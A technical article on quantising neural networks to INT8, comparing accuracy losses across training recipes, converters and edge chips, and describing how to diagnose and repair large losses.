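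Hailo's figures don't isolate the effect of model size. Its ViT-L scores 83.2% in floating point, a point below the ViT-B it lists for the Hailo-15L, so the two networks probably had different training. Hailo also reports that DeiT-B lost 1.8 points on the Hailo-15L but 1.1 on the Hailo-15H with the same compiler version. Rounding to one decimal place could explain at most 0.2 points of that 0.7-point difference, so the chip or its settings must account for most of it.

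The compiler may also treat large networks differently. Hailo's *Model Optimization* says that weights and activations can use 4, 8 or 16 bits. According to a reply on the company's forum to GGURIg, who asked about 4-bit attention layers, the default for large models is 4 bits for 20% of the weights. In another thread, *Dataflow compiler hailo command*, the compiler's log includes a recommendation to use stronger compression for any network with more than 10 million parameters. DeiT-S has about 20 million parameters and DeiT-B about 80 million. Hailo's accuracy tables don't list bit widths, so DeiT-B's larger loss may come from 4-bit weights rather than from size.

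Hailo's conversion can also equalise weight ranges and correct biases. That may be why RepVGG-A1 lost only 2.3 points on the Hailo-15L but 65.6 on DEEPX's chip, although the input sizes also differed.

### Old and new weights for the same architecture

PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights come from a simple recipe that trains for 90 passes through ImageNet (epochs) and varies the images only by random cropping and flipping. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the newer recipe, which trains for 600 epochs and makes the task harder by distorting colours and shapes, erasing parts of images, and blending pairs of images together with their labels. It also uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class to about 90% instead of 100%. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, is one-fifth as strong and does not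 apply to batch normalisation's parameters.

Subtracting PyTorch's INT8 accuracies from its FP32 ones shows how the gap changed:

| Network | Weights | FP32 (%) | INT8 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | old | 76.13 | 75.92 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | new | 80.86 | 80.28 | 0.58 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d | old | 79.31 | 78.99 | 0.33 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d | new | 82.83 | 82.57 | 0.26 |

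The ResNet-50 gap grew by 0.37 points, or 183 images, which is probably too much to be chance. ResNeXt-101's gap shrank by only 33 images. That could be chance, so the new weights may have made no difference there. The newer recipe doesn't always widen the gap, and it isn't clear why it did for ResNet-50.

The weaker weight decay is one possible cause. Folding batch normalisation multiplies each filter by γ, and nothing in the newer recipe discourages large values of γ, so weight or activation ranges may be wider. Softer labels are another possible cause. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. The ideal logit margin is then ln(9,001), or about 9.1, whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. Smaller logits usually need smaller ranges and therefore smaller steps, so narrower margins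 matter only if the rounding errors don't shrink in proportion.

Neither explanation has direct support. PyTorch reports how much each change to the recipe affected FP32 accuracy, such as 0.32 points for label smoothing and 0.53 for tuning weight decay, but not the INT8 accuracy after each one. Converting the network to INT8 after each step would show which change widened the gap.

Despite the larger gap, the new ResNet-50 weights are still 4.36 points more accurate than the old ones in INT8.

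### Four training recipes for one small transformer

Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, compared four sets of weights for ViT-S/16. One set comes from the original DeiT recipe and two from its successor, DeiT3. The fourth comes from a separate ViT study. Two of the four networks started by training on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes, before learning the usual 1,000. Kuang and Wong converted all four with RepQ-ViT and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table gives the gaps in points, where W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations:

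| Weights | FP32 (%) | W8A8 | W6A6 | W4A8 | W8A4 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ImageNet-1k only | 79.79 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 4.96 | 6.42 | 11.85 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-1k only | 81.30 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 6.53 | 7.25 | 14.43 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22k first | 82.70 | 0.11 | 1.32 | 9.21 | 6.41 | 17.41 |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k first | 81.34 | 0.19 | 1.07 | 5.85 | 8.16 | 16.53 |

At 8 bits, the accuracy loss differs by at most 0.12 points between recipes, so the network with the best FP32 accuracy also has the best INT8 accuracy. At 4 bits, the order nearly reverses. DeiT, the least accurate network in FP32, becomes the most accurate, at 67.9%. The DeiT3 network trained on ImageNet-22k falls from first to third, at 65.3%.

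The training recipe also affects whether weights or activations are harder to quantise. The DeiT3 network with ImageNet-22k training loses more accuracy when its weights go to 4 bits, while the ViT loses more when its activations do. An engineer who wants to store only the weights in 4 bits would therefore draw different conclusions from the W4A8 column than from the W4A4 column.

Kuang and Wong suggest that DeiT's heavy image distortions help at 4 bits because such training can settle in a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the error, so rounding does less damage. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distortions, because DeiT also differs from the others in training length, optimiser settings and not capping large training updates. The effect of pretraining isn't isolated either, because the two DeiT3 recipes use different distortions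 and training lengths. Kuang and Wong note that pretraining doesn't explain every result.

At 8 bits, one difference appears in the probabilities rather than the top classes. For the DeiT3 network with ImageNet-22k training, the average negative log-likelihood of the correct class (lower is better) rose from 0.733 in FP32 to 0.819 at W8A8, so the typical probability for the correct class fell from about 0.48 to 0.44. For the other three networks, the negative log-likelihood rose by less than 0.01. Software that uses the probabilities, for example to send doubtful images to a person, may therefore behave differently even after a conversion that lowers top-1 accuracy by only 0.11 points.

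### Training a transformer to quantise well

Tong and colleagues changed the training method to reduce the accuracy lost in later quantisation. Their method, Colinearity Decay, targets pairs of matrices that the network applies one after the other. Suppose the first matrix, W₁, multiplies one direction of its input by 10 and another by 1. A row of the second matrix, W₂, that responds only to the strong direction produces an output ten times larger than a row with the same norm that responds only to the weak one. Ordinary weight decay shrinks both rows at the same rate because it acts on each matrix separately.

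Colinearity Decay instead penalises the size of the product W₂W₁. After each training step's gradients are ready, it updates the second matrix:

W₂ ← W₂ − ηλ W₂W₁W₁ᵀ

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength. In the example, the row that reads the strong direction shrinks 100 times as fast as the other row. Tong and colleagues apply this to LayerNorm's factors and the linear layers after them, to two of the matrices in attention, and to the two linear layers that follow attention. They also reduce ordinary weight decay to keep the total penalty about the same. The network's structure doesn't change, so the method adds no inference time.

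They compared it with ordinary training and with TWEO, an earlier method that penalises large activations directly. The quantised results are all W4A4:

| Network and training | Unquantised (%) | Largest block output | RepQ-ViT (%) | APHQ-ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ordinary | 81.44 | 251 | 76.47 | 78.54 |
| ViT-B, TWEO | 81.23 | 19 | 73.86 | 76.41 |
| ViT-B, Colinearity Decay | 81.63 | 162 | 77.78 | 78.58 |
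| Swin-T, ordinary | 81.09 | 498 | 71.29 | 79.43 |
| Swin-T, TWEO | 81.15 | 48 | 76.26 | 79.07 |
| Swin-T, Colinearity Decay | 81.25 | 140 | 76.48 | 79.68 |

The benefit of special training depends heavily on the converter. Colinearity Decay raised Swin-T's accuracy by 5.2 points with RepQ-ViT but by only 0.25 with APHQ-ViT. ViT-B gained 1.3 points with RepQ-ViT and 0.03 points (16 images) with APHQ-ViT. A better converter apparently recovers most of the accuracy that the special training would have added.

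The size of the largest activation is a poor predictor of accuracy loss from quantisation. TWEO reduced it more than tenfold in ViT-B, yet 4-bit accuracy fell by over two points with both converters. Tong and colleagues also added their penalty to the training loss instead of updating the weights separately. One ViT-B trained this way scored 81.36% unquantised, almost the same as with ordinary training, and had smaller extreme activations, but its 4-bit accuracy with RepQ-ViT was 43.42%. Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same unquantised accuracy can therefore differ by 33 points after conversion.

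The accuracy lost to quantisation also depends on the task. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained ViT-B on nine image datasets. With ordinary training, the W4A4 accuracy loss ranged from 0.6 points on EuroSAT (satellite images) to 12.2 on SmallNORB (photographs of toys). Colinearity Decay reduced the average loss from 3.8 to 2.9 points. The loss published for ImageNet may therefore not match the loss for a classifier fine-tuned on other images.

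Tong and colleagues tested only GPT-2 at 8 bits, not image classifiers. They measured perplexity, a score for next-word prediction in which lower is better. The small GPT-2 with ordinary training had a perplexity of 17.52 in BF16. An 8-bit conversion that gave each token its own activation scale raised this to 17.78, or 17.74 with Colinearity Decay. With one scale per tensor and the attention multiplications also in 8 bits, perplexity was 30.05 with ordinary training and 23.70 with Colinearity Decay. Colinearity Decay may therefore help 8-bit vision transformers on chips that allow only one activation scale per tensor, but there is little accuracy to recover in networks like Kuang and Wong's, which lose less than 0.2 points at W8A8.

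## Finding and repairing a large INT8 loss

A ResNet-50 that loses three points of accuracy in INT8, or a ViT-B that loses ten, usually has a specific fault that an engineer can find. The quickest search starts with the whole network and narrows down to single layers, because the early tests rule out many causes in one or two runs. Repairs range from changing a setting, which takes minutes, to retraining, which can take days and needs labelled images. Sometimes it is best to deploy the network in FP16 instead of INT8.

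### Narrowing down the cause

Nagel and colleagues recommend first running the converted network with quantisation switched off or set to 32 bits. Its accuracy should match that of the original FP32 network. If it doesn't, the conversion itself has a fault, such as wrong preprocessing or a mistake in folding batch normalisation, and changing the quantisation scales won't fix it.

The engineer then quantises only the weights and, in a separate run, only the activations, to see which causes the loss. MobileNetV2 fell to the level of random guessing in INT8 with one scale per weight tensor, but stayed within one percentage point of its FP32 accuracy with 8-bit activations and FP32 weights, so the weights caused nearly all the loss. The engineer can repair loss from the weights with per-channel scales, cross-layer equalisation, bias correction or learned rounding, and loss from the activations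 with a different calibration rule.

A network can have problems with both its weights and its activations. In tests by Wu and colleagues, per-channel scales fixed the weight problem in EfficientNet-B0, but 8-bit activations then lowered accuracy by nearly five points even with the best calibration rule. The two tests are therefore worth repeating after each repair.

Dynamic quantisation can also help check calibration, because it doesn't fix activation ranges in advance. In *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI*, Fernandez, Valdes and colleagues (2026) used ONNX Runtime to convert networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. ResNet-152 scored 89.08% in FP32, 84.30% with fixed ranges and 88.96% with dynamic ones, which suggests that poor fixed ranges caused most of the loss. Dynamic conversion can also quantise fewer operations, so ranges may not explain all of the recovery.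 EfficientNet-B2, by contrast, fell from 91.18% to 11.08% with dynamic ranges, which makes its weights the likelier cause. This result resembles EfficientNet-B0's collapse with one weight scale per layer.

If quantising the weights and the activations barely lowers accuracy in simulation but the real INT8 model loses several points, the cause is probably a step the simulation omits, such as an addition or the rounding before an activation function. Otherwise, the engineer quantises one layer or block at a time, keeping the rest in FP32, and plots the ranges of the layers whose quantisation lowers accuracy most. The useful plot shows one range per filter for a convolution, and one per channel or token for a transformer.

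| What the ranges show | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Some filters have far larger weights than others | Folded batch normalisation, often in depthwise layers | Per-channel scales or equalisation |
| A few activations lie far above the rest | Outliers that stretch the range | Percentile or entropy calibration |
| The same channels are wide for every image | Uneven inputs to LayerNorm | A power-of-two factor per channel, or 16 bits |
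| A long negative range before Swish | The chip rounds values that Swish would discard | 16 bits, or ReLU6 with retraining |
| Nothing unusual | Small errors that build up over many layers | Fine-tuning or quantisation-aware training |

Nagel and colleagues used this procedure on BERT, a text transformer, and found a few activation arrays with extreme ranges. They kept those as 16-bit integers and the rest as 8-bit integers, which limited the loss to 0.63 points on a standard set of language tasks.

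### Ranking the layers

Wu and colleagues quantised one layer at a time, ranked the layers by how much accuracy the network lost, and returned the worst ones to floating point until the network was accurate enough. Testing every combination of layers is infeasible, since the 82 convolutions in EfficientNet-B0 allow 2^82 of them. *Efficient AI Model Deployment Using Quantization Analysis Tool* (2026) describes software that automates the layer-by-layer testing and labels each operation as having low, medium or high sensitivity to quantisation.

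The tests needn't use the full validation set. If quantising a layer changes 2% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, 10,000 images give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points on the change in accuracy, which is enough to find a layer that lowers accuracy by half a point.

This approach works best when a few layers cause most of the loss. *Exploring Neural Networks Quantization via Layer-Wise Quantization Analysis* (2020) reports that this is usually the case, and that the losses from single layers add up to roughly the loss of the whole network. The object detector DETR is an exception. Shin found that quantising only its convolutional part lowered the detection score by 0.155, quantising only its transformer part lowered it by 0.182, and quantising both lowered it by 0.181. The losses did not add up, and repairing either part alone would have left most of the loss in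 place. Keeping the 36 attention-score multiplications in floating point recovered only 0.004. BERT was another exception, as Wu and colleagues had to leave 141 of its 244 layers in floating point to get within 1% of its FP32 score.

Some engineers try to avoid the repeated accuracy tests by ranking layers with an error formula. The most common is the signal-to-quantisation-noise ratio (SQNR), which for values x and their rounded versions x̂ is

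SQNR = 10 × log₁₀(Σ x² / Σ (x − x̂)²) decibels

At a signal-to-quantisation-noise ratio (SQNR) of 40 decibels, the typical error is 1% of the typical value. Shin compared each layer's SQNR with the change in top-1 accuracy on the full validation set and found essentially no rank correlation (−0.030 over 21 layers, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation).

A layer's SQNR may be only weakly linked to the accuracy loss, because it measures the size of the errors rather than their effect on the prediction. A depthwise filter with small weights can round to zero when it shares a scale with a much larger filter, but its errors are tiny beside the larger filter's values, so the layer's SQNR could still be high.

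One test on 21 layers doesn't settle the matter, though. With so few layers, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41, which rules out a strong link but not a moderate one. ResNet-18 also has 21 convolutional and linear layers, so the test may cover only that network, which converts well. If 21 layers shared the 0.12 points that Shin's conversion lost equally, each would account for about three more wrong answers on 50,000 images. If quantising a layer made 50 right answers wrong and 47 wrong answers right, the standard error of that three-image loss would be about ten images. Chance would then largely decide how the layers ranked by accuracy, and no formula could reliably predict the ranking.

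SQNR did much better on language models. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) compared it with the increase in perplexity when each layer alone ran in INT8. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.76, so SQNR put about 88% of pairs of layers in the right order. Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the quantised and original models did slightly better, at 0.79. Both metrics measure the error at the model's output, after the later layers have reduced or amplified it. Perplexity also responds to small changes in probability, whereas top-1 accuracy can change only when an image's predicted class changes.

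The divergence between the FP32 and INT8 class probabilities is a sensible way to rank an image classifier's layers when their accuracy losses are too small to tell apart. If the network has lost several points of accuracy, measuring accuracy is more direct. *RAMP* (2026), a study of vision models on small CPUs, argues that finding the most vulnerable layers matters more than predicting each layer's exact loss. It reports that testing one layer at a time ranked the layers well enough to choose mixed-precision settings that avoided a collapse in accuracy.

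### Cheap repairs: scales, ranges and a few floating-point layers

Wu and colleagues' results allow a comparison of most repairs on the same two networks. All of these are top-1 accuracies:

| Version | MobileNetV1 (%) | EfficientNet-B0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 71.88 | 76.85 |
| INT8 weights only, one scale per layer | 66.88 | 12.93 |
| INT8 weights only, one scale per channel | 71.59 | 76.72 |
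| INT8 weights and activations, full range | 69.51 | 22.30 |
| INT8 weights and activations, best calibration rule | 70.39 | 72.06 |
| Most sensitive layers left in floating point | 71.50 | 76.35 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 72.07 | 76.95 |

Per-channel scales are the first repair to try if the chip supports them, because they need no data and many converters use them by default. Trying two or three calibration rules takes only a few more runs.

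Returning a few layers to floating point often recovers most of the remaining accuracy loss. MobileNetV1 needed only two of its 28 layers in floating point to reach 71.50%, even though the conversion used the full activation range, which was not the best calibration rule. EfficientNet-B0 needed ten of 82. EfficientNet-B3 reached 81.27%, 0.34 points below FP32, with three of 131 layers in floating point. Wu and colleagues give its accuracy before this change as 76.96% with 99.99% calibration, but elsewhere they list 80.28% for that rule and 76.96% for entropy calibration, so the three layers recovered either 4.3 points or 1.0 point.

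Wu and colleagues simulated these versions, so their results show accuracy but not speed. On a GPU, the sensitive layers would normally run in FP16, which should be just as accurate in a convolutional network. Each switch between INT8 and FP16 takes time, so ten scattered layers can add more time than ten consecutive ones. An integer-only chip may offer 16-bit integers instead.

Excluding individually chosen layers from quantisation is safer than excluding whole types of operation. Fernandez and colleagues quantised only the convolutions of EfficientNet-B2 and left everything else in FP32. Accuracy still fell from 91.18% to 64.86%, probably because some of the convolutions were sensitive to quantisation.

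### Learned rounding

Converters normally round each weight to the nearest integer, which minimises the error in each weight but not necessarily in the layer's output. Suppose a filter has two weights of 0.4 steps each and both inputs are 1, so the exact output is 0.8 steps. Rounding both weights to 0 gives an error of 0.8 steps, while rounding one up to 1 and the other down to 0 gives an error of 0.2.

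Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, compared ways of rounding the weights in the first layer of ResNet-18 to 4 bits. Rounding to nearest gave 52.29% accuracy. They then tried 100 random roundings, in which each weight was more likely to go to the closer integer. Of these, 48 were more accurate than rounding to nearest, and the best reached 63.06%.

Their method, AdaRound, searches for a good choice systematically. If rounding changes the weights by Δw, the training loss of the network changes by approximately

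Δwᵀg + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a fully trained network g is close to zero, so only the second term matters. H is too large to compute for a whole network, but under some simplifying assumptions, minimising this term is the same as minimising the average squared error in each layer's output. AdaRound therefore treats each layer in turn and minimises

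‖f(Wx) − f(W̃x̂)‖² + λ Σ (1 − |2h − 1|^β)

W̃ = s × clip(floor(W / s) + h, lowest integer, highest integer)

Here W is the layer's original weights, s is the scale and f is the activation function. The original layer receives its normal input x, while the quantised layer receives x̂, the output of the layers that AdaRound has already rounded, so the learning also compensates for errors from those layers. Each weight has its own h between 0 (round down) and 1 (round up). The second term is zero when every h is 0 or 1 and largest when every h is 0.5. Its strength near the middle depends on β. β starts high so that h can move freely, then falls to push each h towards 0 or 1.

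The method needs no labels. Applying it to ResNet-18 with 1,024 images took ten minutes on a 2017 graphics card. With 4-bit weights and FP32 activations, it raised the model's accuracy from 23.99% to 68.60%, about a point below the FP32 model.

AdaRound helps much less at 8 bits, where the steps are about a seventeenth as wide as at 4 bits. With one scale per weight tensor, MobileNetV2 reached 70.99% accuracy at W8A8 using Nagel and colleagues' recommended conversion, which includes AdaRound. Equalisation and bias correction, which need no images, had already reached 71.19%. AdaRound is worth trying when the weights-only test shows a loss that per-channel scales don't repair, but it can't be expected to fix an INT8 conversion whose activation ranges are poor.

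### Changing operations and retraining

Replacing an operation that quantises poorly can work well, as when Google's engineers replaced Swish with ReLU6 in EfficientNet-Lite. But the network has to be retrained, because its weights were learned with the old operation, and the new version may be less accurate in FP32.

Quantisation-aware training (QAT) keeps the architecture and adapts the weights. The software rounds weights and activations during the forward pass, as in simulated INT8. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the network from learning, so the backward pass uses a slope of 1 for values inside the range and 0 outside it. Wu and colleagues call this the straight-through estimator. Training usually starts from the finished FP32 network and lasts a small fraction of the original schedule.

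In NVIDIA's tests on an A100, ten epochs of further training recovered about four of the five points that EfficientNet-B0 lost in plain conversion, and cut MobileNetV1's gap from 1.29 to 0.17 points. EfficientNet-B3's gap narrowed less, from 2.48 to 1.88 points after 20 epochs. The ResNets' accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points either way, so there was little to repair.

QAT can also give lower accuracy than plain conversion. On EfficientNet-Lite with per-channel scales, Nagel and colleagues got 75.39% from plain conversion and 74.75% from QAT. The training recipe may affect accuracy as much as the rounding does. Wu and colleagues lacked the image distortions used to train their EfficientNet-B3, and fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 81.61% to 81.3% even in FP32. A fair test of QAT compares it with an FP32 network fine-tuned in the same way.

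Calibration still matters with QAT. When Wu and colleagues started QAT from full activation ranges and kept them fixed, Inception v4 reached only 68.38%. Letting training adjust those ranges raised accuracy to only 73.88%, while starting from the best calibrated ranges and keeping them fixed gave 80.14%, slightly above the original FP32 accuracy. Training should also use folded batch normalisation, as the chip will, so that the weights adapt to the rounding errors that will occur there.

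### A raptor classifier that stayed in FP16

*Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices*, another paper by Nishikawa, explains why its EfficientNet-B0 stayed in FP16. The classifier identifies birds of prey near wind turbines, so that an operator can stop a turbine before a collision. It has 30 milliseconds to process each image on a Jetson Orin Nano. Nishikawa tested each version on the same 1,882 images:

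| Version | Accuracy (%) | GPU time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 92.67 | 3.14 |
| INT8, converted with TensorRT's entropy calibration | 84.75 | 2.37 |
| INT8 after QAT | 88.95 | 5.97 |
| INT8, without squeeze-and-excitation and with ReLU6 | 15.30 | 1.15 |

Quantisation-aware training (QAT) started from a network with explicit quantise and dequantise steps. After calibration, this network scored 15.9%, about the same as guessing. Training raised its score by 73 points but left it 3.7 points below FP16.

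The same architecture had scored 84.75% after plain conversion with TensorRT's own calibrator, so the 15.9% can't be a fixed property of EfficientNet-B0 in INT8. Wu and colleagues' version fell to a similar level with either one weight scale per layer or the full activation range. Testing the weights and activations separately might have exposed a fault that took less work to repair than retraining. The modified network may have had a similar fault, because it fell from about 88% in FP32 to 15.30% even though its ReLU6 functions should have kept the activations in a narrow range.

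The QAT version was also 1.9 times slower than FP16. TensorRT normally merges the quantise and dequantise steps with the neighbouring layers into one integer operation, but here it could not merge all of them, and the leftover conversions took extra time. With a newer version of TensorRT on a server GPU, the QAT version was still 1.66 times slower than FP16. QAT does not always cause this slowdown, since NVIDIA's EfficientNet-B0 took 0.67 milliseconds after plain conversion and 0.68 after QAT. The placement of the quantise steps and the software that inserts them probably explain the difference.

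FP16 was the right choice given these results. Its predictions matched FP32's on all but one image, and it used about a tenth of the time allowed. The fastest usable INT8 version would have saved 0.8 milliseconds but lost 7.9 points of accuracy.

### Light and heavy repairs on an edge accelerator

Piechocki and colleagues compared repairs of increasing cost in their Hailo-8L test, which retrained only the final FP32 layer. Apart from the plain conversion, every version used equalisation:

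- Equalisation alone.
- Equalisation and bias correction, using 64 unlabelled images.
- Equalisation and fine-tuning for four epochs on 1,024 images, in which the INT8 network learns to imitate the FP32 one (knowledge distillation).
- Equalisation and AdaRound on all layers, with 256 images and 320 epochs.

Equalisation or bias correction was typically enough for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-Lite4. MobileNetV3 and FastViT-SA12, a hybrid of convolution and attention, needed fine-tuning or AdaRound. Piechocki and colleagues report large gaps even with the best repair, although they write that these stronger methods can keep accuracy close to FP32. FastViT did worse than MobileNetV3, losing 21.0 points on CIFAR-100 (from 71.19% to 50.19%) and 8.3 on Oxford-IIIT Pet.

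The slowest method was not always the best. FastViT did better with fine-tuning than with AdaRound on both datasets, while MobileNetV3 did better with AdaRound. Piechocki and colleagues recommend trying fine-tuning before AdaRound when time is limited.

The results probably overstate how hard these two networks are to repair. Hailo itself reports a loss of only 3.1 points for FastViT-SA12, and Piechocki and colleagues could have calibrated with images from the target task instead of ImageNet photographs with almost no extra effort.

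Simulations can also overstate how well a repair will work on a chip. Shin tried SmoothQuant on DETR. SmoothQuant shifts part of the large activation ranges into the weights of the next layer. It recovered 59.9% of the lost detection score in simulation but only about 9% on the device, where the software could apply INT8 to just some layers.

### Choosing INT8, mixed precision or FP16

The choice depends on the largest acceptable accuracy loss and on the time and memory available, so the engineer should fix these limits before looking at any results. The following order avoids most unnecessary work:

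1. If the chip supports FP16 and the FP16 version meets the limits, use it. INT8 is worth pursuing only if the extra speed, memory or battery life has a use.
2. Otherwise, convert to INT8 with per-channel weight scales and two or three calibration rules, using images from the target task. Accept the result if the whole 95% interval for the accuracy gap lies below the limit.
3. If the gap is too large, run the diagnosis above. If a few layers cause most of the loss, return them to FP16, or to 16-bit integers on an integer-only chip, adding one at a time until the gap is acceptable.
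4. If the loss is spread over many layers, try fine-tuning against the FP32 network or AdaRound, and then QAT if labelled images and the original training recipe are available.
5. If QAT also fails, choose a network that quantises more easily. A ResNet or EfficientNet-Lite in INT8 may beat a repaired MobileNetV3 or EfficientNet, even if it starts from a lower FP32 accuracy.

After each step, the engineer should time the new version on the target chip. If the chip supports FP16, a mixed-precision or INT8 version that is slower and less accurate than the FP16 version is worth keeping only if the device needs the memory it saves.

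## Checking the deployed model: chips, changed predictions and unusual images

The accuracy change from quantisation depends on the network, the chip and the chip's conversion software, so engineers should measure it again on every device that will run the classifier. Top-1 accuracy is also an incomplete check, because two chips with the same accuracy can label individual images differently, and a small average loss can fall mostly on a few classes, images of one group of people or an unusual kind of photograph.

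### The same network on different vendors' chips

MobileNetV2 loses 0.32 points on DEEPX's chip, 0.7 on Hailo's Hailo-15L and 3.83 in a table from D-Robotics, which makes computing boards for robots. Two other networks appear in all three tables (gaps in points):

| Network | DEEPX | Hailo-15L | D-Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 3.83 |
| RepVGG-A1 | 65.56 | 2.3 | 11.68 |

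D-Robotics doesn't name its RepVGG version, but the number of weights matches RepVGG-A1. DEEPX has the smallest accuracy loss on the first two networks and the largest on the third, so a chip that does well on one network may do badly on another.

The chips may not cause all of these differences. The FP32 accuracy of MobileNetV2 ranges from 71.6% to 72.14% across the tables, so the vendors probably used different weights or preprocessing. In the D-Robotics table, RepViT, a small network for phones, is 0.50 points more accurate in INT8 than in FP32. This difference of 250 images is several times the usual standard error, so the two figures probably come from different test conditions. The 3.83-point loss for MobileNetV2 may include a similar error.

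A chip's software can also ignore part of the file it receives. Shin quantised ResNet-50 and submitted the file, with its scales, to Qualcomm's AI Hub, a service that runs networks on Qualcomm chips. The network compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy was 0.5% because the chip's software had discarded the scales. The file and the preprocessing were not at fault, since the same file scored 75.3% on an x86 processor (the type made by Intel and AMD) and a floating-point version scored 74.5% on the Qualcomm chip. When Qualcomm's own tool quantised the network, accuracy was 73.5%, and each image took 0.75 milliseconds rather than 1.05.

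DEEPX's compiler rejected the same kind of file and produced no model. When DEEPX's software did the quantisation itself, starting from the FP32 network, accuracy was 76.6%. Shin considers rejecting the file safer, because a broken model can't reach a product. Shin used small image sets for some accuracy tests, which makes differences of one or two points between these results uncertain but doesn't cast doubt on the collapse to 0.5%.

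If the vendor's tool must choose the scales, the accuracy depends on that tool. ONNX Runtime's conversion of the object detector DETR lost over a third of its detection score, while DEEPX's lost nothing, although both nominally followed the same recipe. How each tool chose the scales probably explains much of this difference. The amount of integer arithmetic can't explain it, because DEEPX's compiler put more of the network in INT8, including the first attention block. One test used 500 images and the other 5,000, but Shin expects the difference in test images to change the score by only a few percent.

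An engineer should therefore run the paired comparison on the target chip, with the compiler version that will go into the product. If the chip supports floating point, an FP16 run on it is a useful control, as in the Qualcomm test. If FP16 matches the workstation's FP32 accuracy and INT8 doesn't, the fault is almost certainly in the quantisation or the integer kernels. The engineer should repeat the comparison after each compiler update, because an update can change the ranges, the kernels or the operations that stay in floating point.

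### The same INT8 file gives different predictions

Shin's main experiment separates the chip's arithmetic from the choice of scales. It ran one INT8 ResNet-50 file, with fixed scales, on several processors and counted how many of 1,000 images received the same top class from each pair. The FP32 version gave identical predictions on all 1,000 images for every pair that Shin measured. The INT8 results were:

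| Pair of processors | Same integer kernel | Matching INT8 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | yes | 1,000 |
| Cortex-A53 and Raspberry Pi 5 | no | 965 |
| Cortex-A53 and Intel Core i9 | no | 961 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | no | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | no | 958 |
| DEEPX chip and its host CPU | no, and different scales | 939 |

The pairs with different kernels gave different predictions on 3.5% to 4.2% of images, and a CPU and a GPU differed no more than two CPUs did. The last row isn't comparable, because DEEPX's software set its own scales.

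The ONNX Runtime version also differed between some processors, but this doesn't explain the result. The two processors that agreed completely ran different versions (1.23.2 and 1.28.0), and the FP32 predictions matched across all versions. The evidence that a shared kernel guarantees identical predictions is weaker, because it comes from one pair of devices, and zero disagreements in 1,000 images is also consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 0.3%.

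The Jetson's GPU scored 76.2% and its CPU 75.0%, although Shin describes the changed predictions as neutral for accuracy. If both figures refer to the same 1,000 images, the GPU classified 12 more images correctly than the CPU, and the two disagreed on at most 39. Two equally accurate kernels would produce a difference that large only about 5% of the time, so one kernel may be slightly more accurate on this network.

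Such disagreements matter most when a system compares two processors to detect faults, as in some cars that run the same calculation on two different chips. If both chips run an INT8 classifier but use different kernels, they will disagree on about one image in 25 even when neither is faulty. The designers could use the same kernel on both chips, but that gives up some of the protection that different hardware provides. They could also compare class scores and allow a small difference, or run the comparison in FP32.

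### How rounding makes chips disagree

Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, traced such disagreements to the rescaling and rounding that follow an integer layer's 32-bit sum. Chen swapped one INT8 kernel for another in a program that runs language models, keeping the GPU, weights and prompts the same. With the smaller model, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart, but in the largest test, none of the 64 generated texts matched between the kernels.

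The sums can't be the cause, because the longest has 12,288 products, far too few to overflow a 32-bit integer, so every total is exact whatever order the chip adds the products in. Chen then gave both kernels identical integers in 448 layers, and their BF16 outputs never differed by more than one step. When Chen changed the weight scales to powers of two, the outputs became identical, because multiplying by a power of two normally changes only a number's exponent and needs no rounding.

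When a classifier rounds each layer's output to INT8, the steps between values are much coarser than in floating point, so two kernels that round a value differently give results a whole INT8 step apart. One cause is double rounding, where a kernel rounds an intermediate result before rounding the final one. For example, 12,415.7 divided by 256 is about 48.499, which rounds to 48. A kernel that first rounds 12,415.7 to 12,416 gets exactly 48.5 and rounds it up to 49.

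TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT, uses both methods. veblush reports in *Standardize TFLM Reference Kernels to Single Rounding Requantization* that its optimised kernels round once, while its reference kernels and its version for microcontrollers round twice, which makes about 1.8% of results off by one. A model tested in Python on a desktop computer may therefore use different arithmetic from the same model on a microcontroller.

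Kernels can also round ties differently, taking 0.5 up to 1 or to the nearest even number, 0. Deakin (2024), in *Make quantization rounding consistent*, describes an Arm routine for converting real numbers to INT8 in which the main loop and the loop for leftover values used different rules, so 0.5 could become 0 or 1 depending on its position in the array. The fix made both loops round ties to even.

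These errors are small, so they mainly change predictions that were nearly ties. Chen compared the next-word predictions of the two kernels at 16,384 positions in the same texts. In a random pair of one changed and one unchanged prediction, the changed one has the smaller logit margin about 94% of the time. Chen tested language models, but Rane found the same pattern when comparing FP32 and INT8 image classifiers.

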